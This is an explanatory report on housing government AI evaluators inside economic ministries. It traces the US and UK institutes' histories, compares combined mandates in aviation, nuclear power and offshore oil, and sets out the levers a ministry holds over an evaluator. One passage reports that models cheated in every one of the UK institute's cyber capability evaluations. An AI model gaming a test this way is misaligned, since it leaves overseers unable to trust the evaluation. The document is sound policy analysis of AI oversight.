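# Placing AI Oversight Inside Commerce, Industry and Technology Ministries

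## What AI evaluators are and why economic ministries house them

An AI evaluator is a public body that tests artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Its staff might measure how much a model helps someone break into a computer network, or how easily a user can talk the model out of refusing a question about nerve agents. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. Evaluators usually have no power to regulate, so they can report that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market.

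A government evaluator normally sits inside a parent ministry, whose minister answers for it. In most cases, that ministry's main task is economic growth. The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory inside the Commerce Department. The British one, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Japanese one sits in an agency of the industry ministry. In these countries, the minister who wants AI companies to invest and sell more is therefore also responsible for the people who look for faults in their products.

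### How a test runs

In a standard pre-deployment evaluation, the evaluator tests a model before its developer releases it, usually by agreement with the developer. An evaluator without legal powers needs that agreement to get access to the model. The British institute's founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes this dependence clear. The leading companies had promised priority access to the institute's predecessor, and ministers could only undertake to seek the same for the institute.

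When a developer lends an unreleased model, staff may first test its ability at cyberattacks with capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a mock network on which the model must carry out a sequence of steps. The UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on two ranges of its own design early in 2026. That spring it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. For chemical and biological weapons, staff assess whether the model makes the work meaningfully easier for someone who intends harm. Other staff test the safeguards by looking for prompts that get the model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

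The results need interpretation. Many current tests concern AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves with software tools. The UK AI Security Institute found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing it may use. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score therefore depends partly on how long the staff let the model run, which shortcuts they count as success and what they try next when it fails, and outsiders see few of those decisions.

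After testing, the staff write up their findings for the developer, which can then repair a safeguard before release. Other parts of government may also receive the findings, and sometimes the public does. In late 2024 the British and American evaluators published reports on two models they had tested jointly before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK AI Security Institute's more general *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pooled two years of testing to describe how fast AI abilities were rising.

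The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. Models do not pass or fail these evaluations. The department said that the institute would not designate any system "safe", and it disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. Some of this caution has a good technical reason. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but a test that finds nothing may mean only that the testers did not look hard enough.

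### Regulators, standards bodies and accident investigators

A regulator has legal power to make binding rules or to enforce them, for example by ordering a recall. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses cars as a comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. An AI evaluator runs similar tests on AI systems, but it can choose whether to publish the results and has no power to prescribe standards. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

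The American position is similar, and President Donald Trump wrote it into an executive order in June 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order keeps a voluntary window for early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities, and explicitly forbids treating that window as a licensing or clearance requirement. An earlier draft had proposed voluntary government prescreening.

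A standards body writes technical norms, many of them voluntary standards that firms may adopt but are not legally bound to follow. The distinction between a standards body and an evaluator is harder to maintain in the United States, because the evaluator is part of NIST, a standards institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the evaluator's official description, says that it tests models and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. It also names the center as industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems.

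Like AI evaluators, accident investigators cannot make rules, and in this respect they are the closest comparison. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, determines causes and issues recommendations, and its influence depends on people believing its findings. But it investigates after the harm, whereas evaluators try to find dangers beforehand. Federal law also requires the board to make its accident reports public. Evaluators mostly have publication discretion, meaning they can decide whether to publish a finding and have no legal duty to do so. The British institute's founding paper commits it to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public, which leaves the institute to decide almost all the details.

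If a ministry pressures a regulator, the regulator still has its statute, its rulebook and its power to impose penalties. An evaluator has only its findings, so anyone who can decide which tests it runs or which results are released controls most of what it has to offer.

### From Bletchley to an international network

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the new institute on 26 October, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the Technology Secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there that AI poses significant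 risks.

A day earlier, on 1 November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told the summit that the United States would set up its own institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it under NIST and gave it the lead on AI safety and trust across the federal government, particularly in evaluating the most advanced models. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to help Commerce carry out the duties the order assigned to it.

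Other governments followed over the next year. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, several of them signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, they launched a standing group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It describes them as technical organisations. Some are institutes in their own right and others are offices with a government mandate to support safety and evaluation work.

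A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a refocusing on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, and they met again in Seoul that July.

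The American body has had three names, which can make the record confusing to read:

- It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute.
- On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary under Trump, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, read the change as a move of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.
- By 12 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

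Official pages sometimes use an organization's later name when describing earlier events. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the name CAISI existed. The British institute has changed its name once, replacing "Safety" with "Security".

### Why commerce and technology departments

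Putting the American institute in Commerce made sense because the department already handled much of the government's AI work. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) noted that Biden's order had NIST lead work on many of its guidance documents. NIST had also written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and was running a public working group on generative AI. Raimondo explained the choice by citing NIST's long history of developing standards.

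The Commerce Department also had contacts in industry. An evaluator that depends on companies to lend it their models needs a host that those companies respond to. Raimondo had helped secure the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. At Bletchley she told an audience from industry and academia that she would call on many of them to join a consortium around the institute. "The private sector must step up," she said, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. A year later the department counted about 280 members in that consortium. So many firms would probably not have accepted the same invitation so quickly from a police or defence ministry.

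In Britain the choice was closer to inertia. The technology department was already responsible for AI policy, including the white paper on AI regulation and a new unit for tracking AI risks across government. It also had the Taskforce's researchers, and the government's programme of supercomputers for AI research could supply the computing. The founding paper announces that the Taskforce will become the institute but does not discuss which department should house it.

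These are good reasons if the aim is to get a testing team working within months, because machine-learning researchers are scarce and it made sense to build where some already were. The case is weaker on expertise in weapons. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. Defence, energy and intelligence agencies hold most of that knowledge, and economic ministries have to borrow it. Commerce was therefore a convenient host for the American institute, but not the only possible one. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department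 of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The British founding paper also makes an economic case for safety testing. The department argued that by making advanced AI safer, the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" and help the country enjoy the benefits. On this view, safety testing does not conflict with a ministry's aim of promoting growth, because people buy what they trust. That may well be right over the long run, but it is less helpful when an evaluator finds something that would delay a product, embarrass a large investor or strengthen the case for regulation.

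The Taskforce also had promotional duties. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the institute took over the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities as policy functions. Ministers thus separated testing from promotion but kept both in one department, under the same Secretary of State.

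### Two questions about influence

The parent ministry's mission may affect what an evaluator examines, what it publishes, or both. A ministry might let its staff test whatever they like but withhold awkward results, or it might publish everything from a programme that avoids awkward subjects. The second would be much harder to notice because there would be no withheld report to discover.

Surface evidence is enough to make both questions worth asking. The British plan of 2023 covered misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control, along with social harms such as biased outputs and damage to democracy. The American centre's remit in late 2026 focuses its national-security work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit also includes assessing adversaries' systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"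 by foreign governments. That last task is trade policy, which naturally suggests the Commerce Department's influence. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research.

But the White House may also have influenced the centre. According to the same report, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the President's staff ordered the centre to go silent, moving it to a different ministry would not have prevented the silence.

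## Combined promotion and safety mandates: the theory and the precedents

Governments placed safety inspectors alongside an industry's promoters in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil long before anyone tested AI models. In most of these cases, they changed the arrangement only after people had died. Several of the reforms are now decades old, so their results can also be assessed.

### What counts as a combined mandate

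Under a combined mandate, one body or one minister must both promote an industry and guard against its dangers. People often confuse this with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them later or rely on them for information. Capture can happen to an agency whose only duty is safety. Officials under a combined mandate may neglect safety while faithfully following their instructions, because promoting the industry is also their duty.

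A duty to consider growth is weaker than a duty to promote it. Britain's Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to have regard to economic growth in their work. A factory inspector under that duty still has one job and considers growth only in deciding how to do it, for example by avoiding needless paperwork. A rough test for a combined mandate is whether the body would have failed if the industry stopped growing. A factory inspectorate would not have failed.

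A safety unit may also sit in a growth department without having a promotional duty of its own. The minister then holds the combined mandate, which affects the unit only as far as the minister can steer the unit's work. The British AI institute is in this position. The American centre fits this description less well because its own remit includes defending American technology against foreign regulation, which is a promotional task.

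### Why the measurable task wins

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the standard account of how one task can crowd out another when a principal delegates work to an agent. One of its examples is a schoolteacher who earns a bonus based on pupils' test scores. The bigger the bonus, the more the teacher drills the basic skills that the test covers and neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which are much harder to score.

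A ministry with two duties resembles the teacher. Officials can count new investment and new jobs, but good safety work leads to accidents that do not happen, and nobody can count those. Let e₁ be the effort that the ministry puts into growth and e₂ the effort it puts into safety. Suppose that this effort costs the officials

C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort harder than the last. The number k describes how the two tasks interact. If k is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so a busy month of trade promotion makes safety work harder to fit in. If k is negative, they are complements, and work on one makes the other easier.

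The officials receive a reward a₁ for each unit of growth effort and a₂ for each unit of safety effort. They choose the efforts that maximise a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ − C. At the best choice, the reward for a little more effort on each task equals its extra cost:

a₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

a₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving these two equations gives

e₁ = (a₁ − k·a₂) / (1 − k²)

e₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁) / (1 − k²)

The growth reward a₁ enters the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. As long as k is positive, anyone who raises the growth reward lowers safety effort, even if the reward for safety stays exactly where it was. Some numbers make the size of this clearer:

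| Situation | k | Growth reward | Safety reward | Growth effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Weaker growth reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Stronger safety reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Separate teams, one task each | none | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Complementary tasks | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Complementary tasks, weaker growth reward | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

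At the starting point, the safety reward is more than half the growth reward, yet safety gets only about an eighth of the total effort. Cutting the growth reward from 1 to 0.4 quadruples safety effort without any new reward for safety, but nearly eliminates work on growth. Raising the safety reward to 0.9 produces the same safety effort with far less loss of growth work, so any sensible government would prefer it.

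Safety effort is hard to reward unless somebody can observe it well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent dislikes risk, and a reward based on a noisy measure exposes the agent to luck, so the best reward is weaker when the measure is noisier. If nobody can measure a task at all, the principal can encourage it only by weakening the reward for the competing task.

Their solution also shows how far to go. Suppose that nobody can measure safety effort, so that the 0.6 stands for professional pride and the ministry pays nothing for it. Suppose too that everybody can measure growth perfectly. Let each unit of growth effort be worth B₁ to the public and each unit of safety effort B₂. With the cost function above, the best growth reward is then

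a₁ = B₁ − k·B₂

If B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 1.2, the best growth reward is 0.4. So a government that valued safety only slightly more than growth should still cut the growth reward by more than half. Holmstrom and Milgrom also described a more extreme case, in which a builder's work is worthless without care, but no one can measure that care. The best contract then contains no bonus for finishing on time.

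The remaining option is to divide the work. Two teams with one task each have no competing duty to neglect, and the table shows effort rising on both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved, for a model with many small tasks and two agents who put in different amounts of work, that the principal should give the hardest-to-monitor tasks to one agent and the easiest to the other. The economic case for splitting an agency is that the principal can then strongly reward the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

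### Where the model can mislead

Everything above depends on k being positive. The British founding paper's argument that safety helps adoption in effect assumes that k is negative. If it is, the last row of the table shows that cutting the growth reward would reduce safety effort. The sign of k probably varies from one finding to the next.

The model also treats the agent as having a single pool of attention. That describes a minister fairly well, because a minister has one budget to defend and can take on only a limited number of disputes with companies. It is a less accurate description of a testing unit with its own staff, whose cyber specialists do not also work on attracting investment.

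Civil servants also don't usually earn commission. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to American federal agencies and pointed out that politicians have blunter tools than employers do, such as budget cuts, unpleasant hearings and the removal of appointees. Using these tools also takes up politicians' time. The rewards of 1 and 0.6 therefore stand for diffuse incentives, such as having one's work noticed or keeping one's budget. The direction of the model's results is more reliable than their size.

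The model also has only one principal, as does most of Biber's analysis, which treats Congress as the main one to keep the problem manageable. A real agency may receive different instructions from its minister and the head of government. If the pressure to favour industry comes from the head of government, weakening the ministry's growth reward may change very little.

Safety becomes easier to measure after a disaster, when everybody can see that something went wrong, and the reward for preventing a repeat suddenly rises. That would explain why governments tend to reform combined mandates in the months after an accident. It also gives some reason to wonder how long the new attention to safety lasts.

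### What legal scholars add

Biber's main claim is that agencies will underperform on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easily measured ones. Biber argues that this can happen even if the agency's staff want the same things as Congress and no industry has captured the agency. An agency could fix this by learning to measure the neglected goal better, but its habits and professional culture often stop it from trying.

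The US Forest Service is Biber's main example. Congress told it in 1960 to manage the national forests for recreation, wildlife and water as well as timber. The service was full of people committed to timber production, and it was slow to gather information about anything else. It took many years to change course, partly because new kinds of specialists had to join first. Biber conceded that members of Congress had kept asking for more timber, so the service may sometimes have been doing what they wanted when it seemed to be disobeying Congress.

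Biber thought that splitting the agency, the obvious remedy, was of limited use. Nobody would put separate agencies in charge of logging, grazing and hiking in the same valley. Lee (2019) objected more broadly to the idea that each agency should have one core mission. If the agency sets the priority itself, it pays selective attention to its duties. If Congress instead sets it by giving duties to separate agencies, they leave gaps between them, duplicate work and have to spend effort coordinating.

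Another remedy is to keep the agency intact but require it to consider outside views. DeShazo and Freeman, in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), studied the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams. The commission had long favoured quick approvals. In 1986 Congress ordered it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. As Biber recounts, the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and the increase was associated with more participation by the wildlife agencies.

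*Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001), a separate analysis of 933 recommendations that wildlife agencies made on 72 dams relicensed between 1980 and 1996, reached a compatible result. It found that the 1986 law substantially altered the commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. This is fairly good evidence that a legal duty to listen can change an agency's behaviour even when its mission and politics work against the change. Such a duty may be less reliable where the stakes are higher. Biber noted that agencies often avoid criticising one another openly when the political cost is high, and that in the pure form of this arrangement the decision-maker may ignore what it hears.

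*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason seemed to be that they often had to support people under one programme and restrain the same people under another. An economic ministry that both courts an AI company and tests its model fits this description. Researchers agree less about the remedy than about the problem, since the study also warned that separating or ranking the missions can lead to neglected goals and poor coordination.

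### Aviation: deleting the duty to promote

Congress made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both promotion and safety when it created the agency in 1958. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, the FAA had to promote civil aeronautics and regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board had asked for them after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefits did not justify the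 cost. Critics blamed the dual mandate, which had made the officials responsible for safety also look after the airlines' prosperity.

Within five months, Congress ranked the FAA's safety duty above its duty to promote aviation, without really eliminating either. In a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", it put a new item at the head of the FAA's list of public-interest considerations: "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities". It struck out the word "promoting" and an instruction about developing air commerce, but left "encouraging" in place and added a reference to new aviation technology. Under the current code, the FAA's Administrator must still "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" and the building of extra capacity at congested airports.

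The 1996 law that put safety first has two other parts that are relevant to AI evaluators. One gave the FAA more independence from its parent, the Department of Transportation (DOT). The FAA gained authority over its rules, staff and purchasing, and congressional negotiators expected "less oversight by DOT", though the department kept the right to review the costliest regulations. The other part protects safety information that companies volunteer. The FAA may not disclose this information if its Administrator finds that disclosure would discourage companies from supplying it and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

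Twenty-two years later the FAA faced a much worse scandal. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and Congress had repeatedly encouraged it to delegate more. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about how MCAS worked. After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee (2020) also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

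An unpublished FAA risk assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest parallel in this history to an AI evaluation. After the first crash, agency analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

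Removing the FAA's promotional duty did not by itself make the agency independent. By 2018 it had a clear legal instruction to put safety first and considerable freedom from its parent department, but it still depended on Boeing for engineers and information, and Congress still wanted quick approvals. In December 2020 Congress addressed these problems more directly by giving the FAA a say over which Boeing employees may act on its behalf, banning interference with them and strengthening protection for whistleblowers.

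This evidence does not show that the 1996 reform was useless. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But aircraft, training and the sharing of incident data all improved over the same decades, so it would be very hard to show what removing one verb contributed.

### Nuclear power: two splits

The Atomic Energy Commission had an even more plainly combined mandate. Under a 1954 act, it had to both help create a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from it. In 1972 and 1973 the commission held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, where outside critics drew out the doubts of scientists at the government's own laboratories. These hearings, rather than any single accident, badly damaged its standing as a safety regulator and led to its break-up. In 1974, as Biber describes, Congress gave safety to a new Nuclear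 Regulatory Commission and moved development and research to what later became the Department of Energy.

This was a proper separation, with no common minister. Yet most of the new commission's staff came from the old one's regulatory branch and brought its habits with them. In 1979, five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the regulator still had the old promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

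After a legislature separates promotion from safety regulation, a later one can bring some of the promotional purpose back. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This gives the commission a duty to consider growth, but falls well short of restoring the combined mandate of 1954.

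Japan's pre-2011 nuclear regulator is the closest precedent for today's AI evaluators. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, had its own safety mission. But it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which wanted more nuclear power, and officials rotated between the agency and the ministry's promotional offices. A separate commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to double-check the agency's work.

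The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The National Diet's investigation commission (2012) called the accident man-made. It found that regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had known the plant needed stronger protection and had neglected the work. An inquiry for the ministry also confirmed that safety-agency officials had encouraged power companies to fill public meetings with supporters of nuclear energy. Officials who thought of safety as their only job would probably not have done that.

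Even in this case, the parent ministry was only part of the problem. The Diet commission put great weight on regulatory capture, because the power company knew far more about its reactors than the regulators did. A safety agency outside the ministry with the same few experts might have deferred to the company just as readily.

The Diet replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission attached to the Environment Ministry. The new law generally barred the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that their promotions would no longer depend on people whose projects they had examined. The authority required reactors to meet tougher standards before restarting, and in November 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant.

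Its independence has had limits too, because the energy planners who no longer controlled it could still set its agenda. In February 2023 the authority voted four to one to approve new rules to accompany a government plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding required the change.

### Offshore oil: reforms with and without new tools

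Britain's Department of Energy once licensed and promoted North Sea oil production while also inspecting the platforms. In 1980 a government committee reviewed the arrangement, and a majority recommended keeping it over the objections of the committee's trade-union members. On 6 July 1988, weeks after an inspector had visited, the Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned, killing 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. The government accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a workplace regulator with no stake in oil production. It also introduced the safety case, a document in which the operator must show that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. An installation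 cannot operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case.

No British platform has suffered a comparable disaster since. This is the most encouraging of the precedents, but it does not isolate the effect of changing ministries, because the regulator gained a powerful new tool at almost the same time. Even after these changes, the Health and Safety Executive itself reported in 2007 that operators had let safety-critical equipment fall into poor condition on many installations.

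The American reform was more limited. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. It is a clear example of the multitask model, because royalties are easy to measure and prevented blowouts are not. The service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

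On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill (2011) concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight at the Minerals Management Service, which had also lacked the money and expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service's work among a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau, all of which still answered to the Secretary of the Interior.

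The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2016 and again in 2017 that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Splitting the agency had separated inspectors from royalty collectors, but the bureau still answered to the President, and its policy changed with the administration. It tightened its rules on well control in 2016, under President Barack Obama, and loosened some of them in 2019, under Trump.

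The split may have created problems of its own. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) used a formal model to examine reforms of this kind. In the model, competing missions harm an agency because its staff become unsure which goal comes first. But the work behind the goals may need coordination, and in that case keeping both in one agency can be better than separating them. In offshore oil, for example, the officials who decide where companies may drill also determine which hazards inspectors will face. In the model, coordination becomes more valuable just when confusion about priorities does the most damage, so an agency in obvious difficulty is not always a good candidate for splitting.

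### What carries over to a body that only tests

Unlike the bodies in these precedents, an AI evaluator cannot stop an activity or withhold permission for it, which removes some of the pressure. When the FAA grounds a fleet or a nuclear regulator refuses a restart, a company loses money that day, and its allies in government know which officials to contact. An evaluator's finding costs a developer nothing directly unless somebody acts on it. The evaluator's parent ministry may therefore have less reason to interfere with ordinary tests than the Department of Energy had to be lenient with a producing oil platform.

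The reformed British regulator, by contrast, could insist on a safety case, and the Japanese one could keep reactors shut. Those powers probably account for much of what the reforms achieved. A government that moved an AI evaluator out of its economic ministry and changed nothing else would be copying the smaller part of these reforms.

AI evaluators, like the FAA, depend on companies for information. The FAA could legally demand it from Boeing and was still deceived, as Boeing later admitted. An evaluator that needs a developer's consent to see a model is in a weaker position. It also faces the same trade-off that Congress wrote into the 1996 aviation law, in which companies share more if the agency publishes less. Both problems would arise in any ministry, including health or interior.

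Biber's point about information is the one that best applies to AI. The Forest Service neglected to measure wildlife, but hikers and biologists could still walk into a forest and look. Few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. Accidents eventually exposed the failures at Piper Alpha and Fukushima, and investigators could then compare what the inspectors had checked with what had gone wrong. If an AI evaluator never tests for a danger, investigators may never get to make that comparison, or may make it only long after the tests were chosen.

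The wildlife agencies that commented on dam licences are the closest match in this history to an AI evaluator. They could not veto a dam, but their comments still changed the outcome because Congress had ordered a licensing commission to take them seriously. The British and American AI evaluators can also comment on a model, but neither country licenses frontier models, so no licensing commission is required to take their comments seriously.

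## Kinds of independence and the levers a ministry holds

A body that can only comment on AI models needs the freedom to do so. People usually call this freedom independence, a word that covers four things. An evaluator can be independent of the firms whose models it tests, of its parent minister, and of the head of government. It can also be independent in its scientific judgement, meaning that the people who run a test decide which method suits the question and what the results show.

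An evaluator that buys ordinary customer access to every model, runs its tests on its own computers and bars departing staff from joining AI companies for two years gives developers almost no influence over it. But if the minister must approve each report, the evaluator has no independence from the minister. Another evaluator might have its own statute and a guaranteed budget, so that no minister can control it, and still depend on developers to lend it unreleased models and half its engineers.

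An evaluator can also be independent of the head of government but not of the minister, or the reverse. In a coalition, the industry minister may belong to a different party from the prime minister, who has agreed to stay out of the ministry's business. An evaluator in that ministry is protected from pressure by the prime minister but fully exposed to pressure from the minister. Where a president can dismiss ministers at will, a minister might keep a promise never to interfere while the president's staff call the evaluator's director directly.

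Scientific judgement can stay independent in a body that has little other freedom. A ministry may choose a laboratory's topics and keep its reports secret without ever changing its scores. Conversely, the director of a legally independent institute could make staff soften a finding because it contradicts the institute's forecast from the previous year.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measured independence from politicians separately from independence from regulated firms. They suggested that an agency with little independence from politicians should have plenty from firms, since it cannot serve both. This is less reassuring in an economic ministry, where the minister and the companies may want the same thing.

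### Seven control levers

A control lever is a way for a ministry to steer an evaluator. A ministry can use any of the seven below without anyone ordering a change to a result.

The evaluator's legal basis determines how easily someone can change or abolish it. A minister who created the evaluator by order can usually rewrite its remit or close it by order too, but needs the legislature to do so if a statute created it. Howell and Lewis compared 425 US agencies founded between 1946 and 1995 in *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002). Agencies that Congress created by statute had lasted 17.6 years on average when the count stopped, compared with 12.1 years for those that department heads created by order. Leaders had fixed terms in 31% of the statutory agencies and in none of those created by departmental or presidential order.

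A minister who can appoint and dismiss an agency's head can pick someone who already shares the ministry's outlook, and then has little need to interfere. The power not to renew a head's term is more common than dismissal and less conspicuous. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a study of European regulators, describes how Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he had quarrelled with ministers over tough measures against former state-owned utilities. The head of an AI evaluator whose term is about to end might consider that risk before publishing a report that is awkward for the ministry.

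A separate budget line matters because, without one, the parent ministry sets the evaluator's funding internally and can cut it without a public vote. Even bodies with their own line seldom have funding guaranteed for long. *Being an Independent Regulator*, a survey of regulators, found that 88% received their budgets one year at a time. An evaluator funded this way may hesitate to start a three-year study of how models behave over long tasks, and will probably favour quick tests whose results it can present before the next budget round.

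Hiring and pay give a ministry a more selective form of control. AI companies pay machine-learning researchers far more than most civil servants earn, so an evaluator often needs an exemption from normal pay scales. A ministry could grant the exemption for cyber specialists and refuse it for people who study loss of human control, leaving the evaluator with nobody to do that research even though the ministry never prohibited it.

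A ministry can have the same effect by assigning tasks, even when staff numbers stay the same. Suppose an evaluator has 20 testers and the minister asks for an urgent comparison of foreign and domestic models that will occupy eight of them for six months. The request may be reasonable, but it takes 40% of the testers away from their planned work. Written instructions at least let outsiders see the priorities, but only a quarter of the regulators in the same survey received a formal statement of what the government expected.

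A ministry that clears publications can weaken a report without rejecting it. Officials might ask for another round of comments, move the main finding out of the summary or hold the report until after a trade visit. Delay is especially damaging in AI because a finding about a model loses much of its value once the developer has replaced that model. The office that clears a text may also be outside the parent ministry. Lewis (2004) noted in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that under 1996 rules, US agencies had to clear budget testimony to Congress with the White House budget office. Witnesses had to answer questions frankly but avoid volunteering opinions that conflicted with the president's programme.

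Control of agreements with developers is a lever only over bodies that need permission to test. Whoever negotiates the agreement helps decide which models the evaluator can test, for how many days, with which safeguards switched off, and what it can publish. If the ministry negotiating it is also asking the developer to build a data centre, its negotiators may give up a week of testing time to keep the larger deal on track, and the evaluator's staff would see only the final terms.

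### How political scientists measure formal independence

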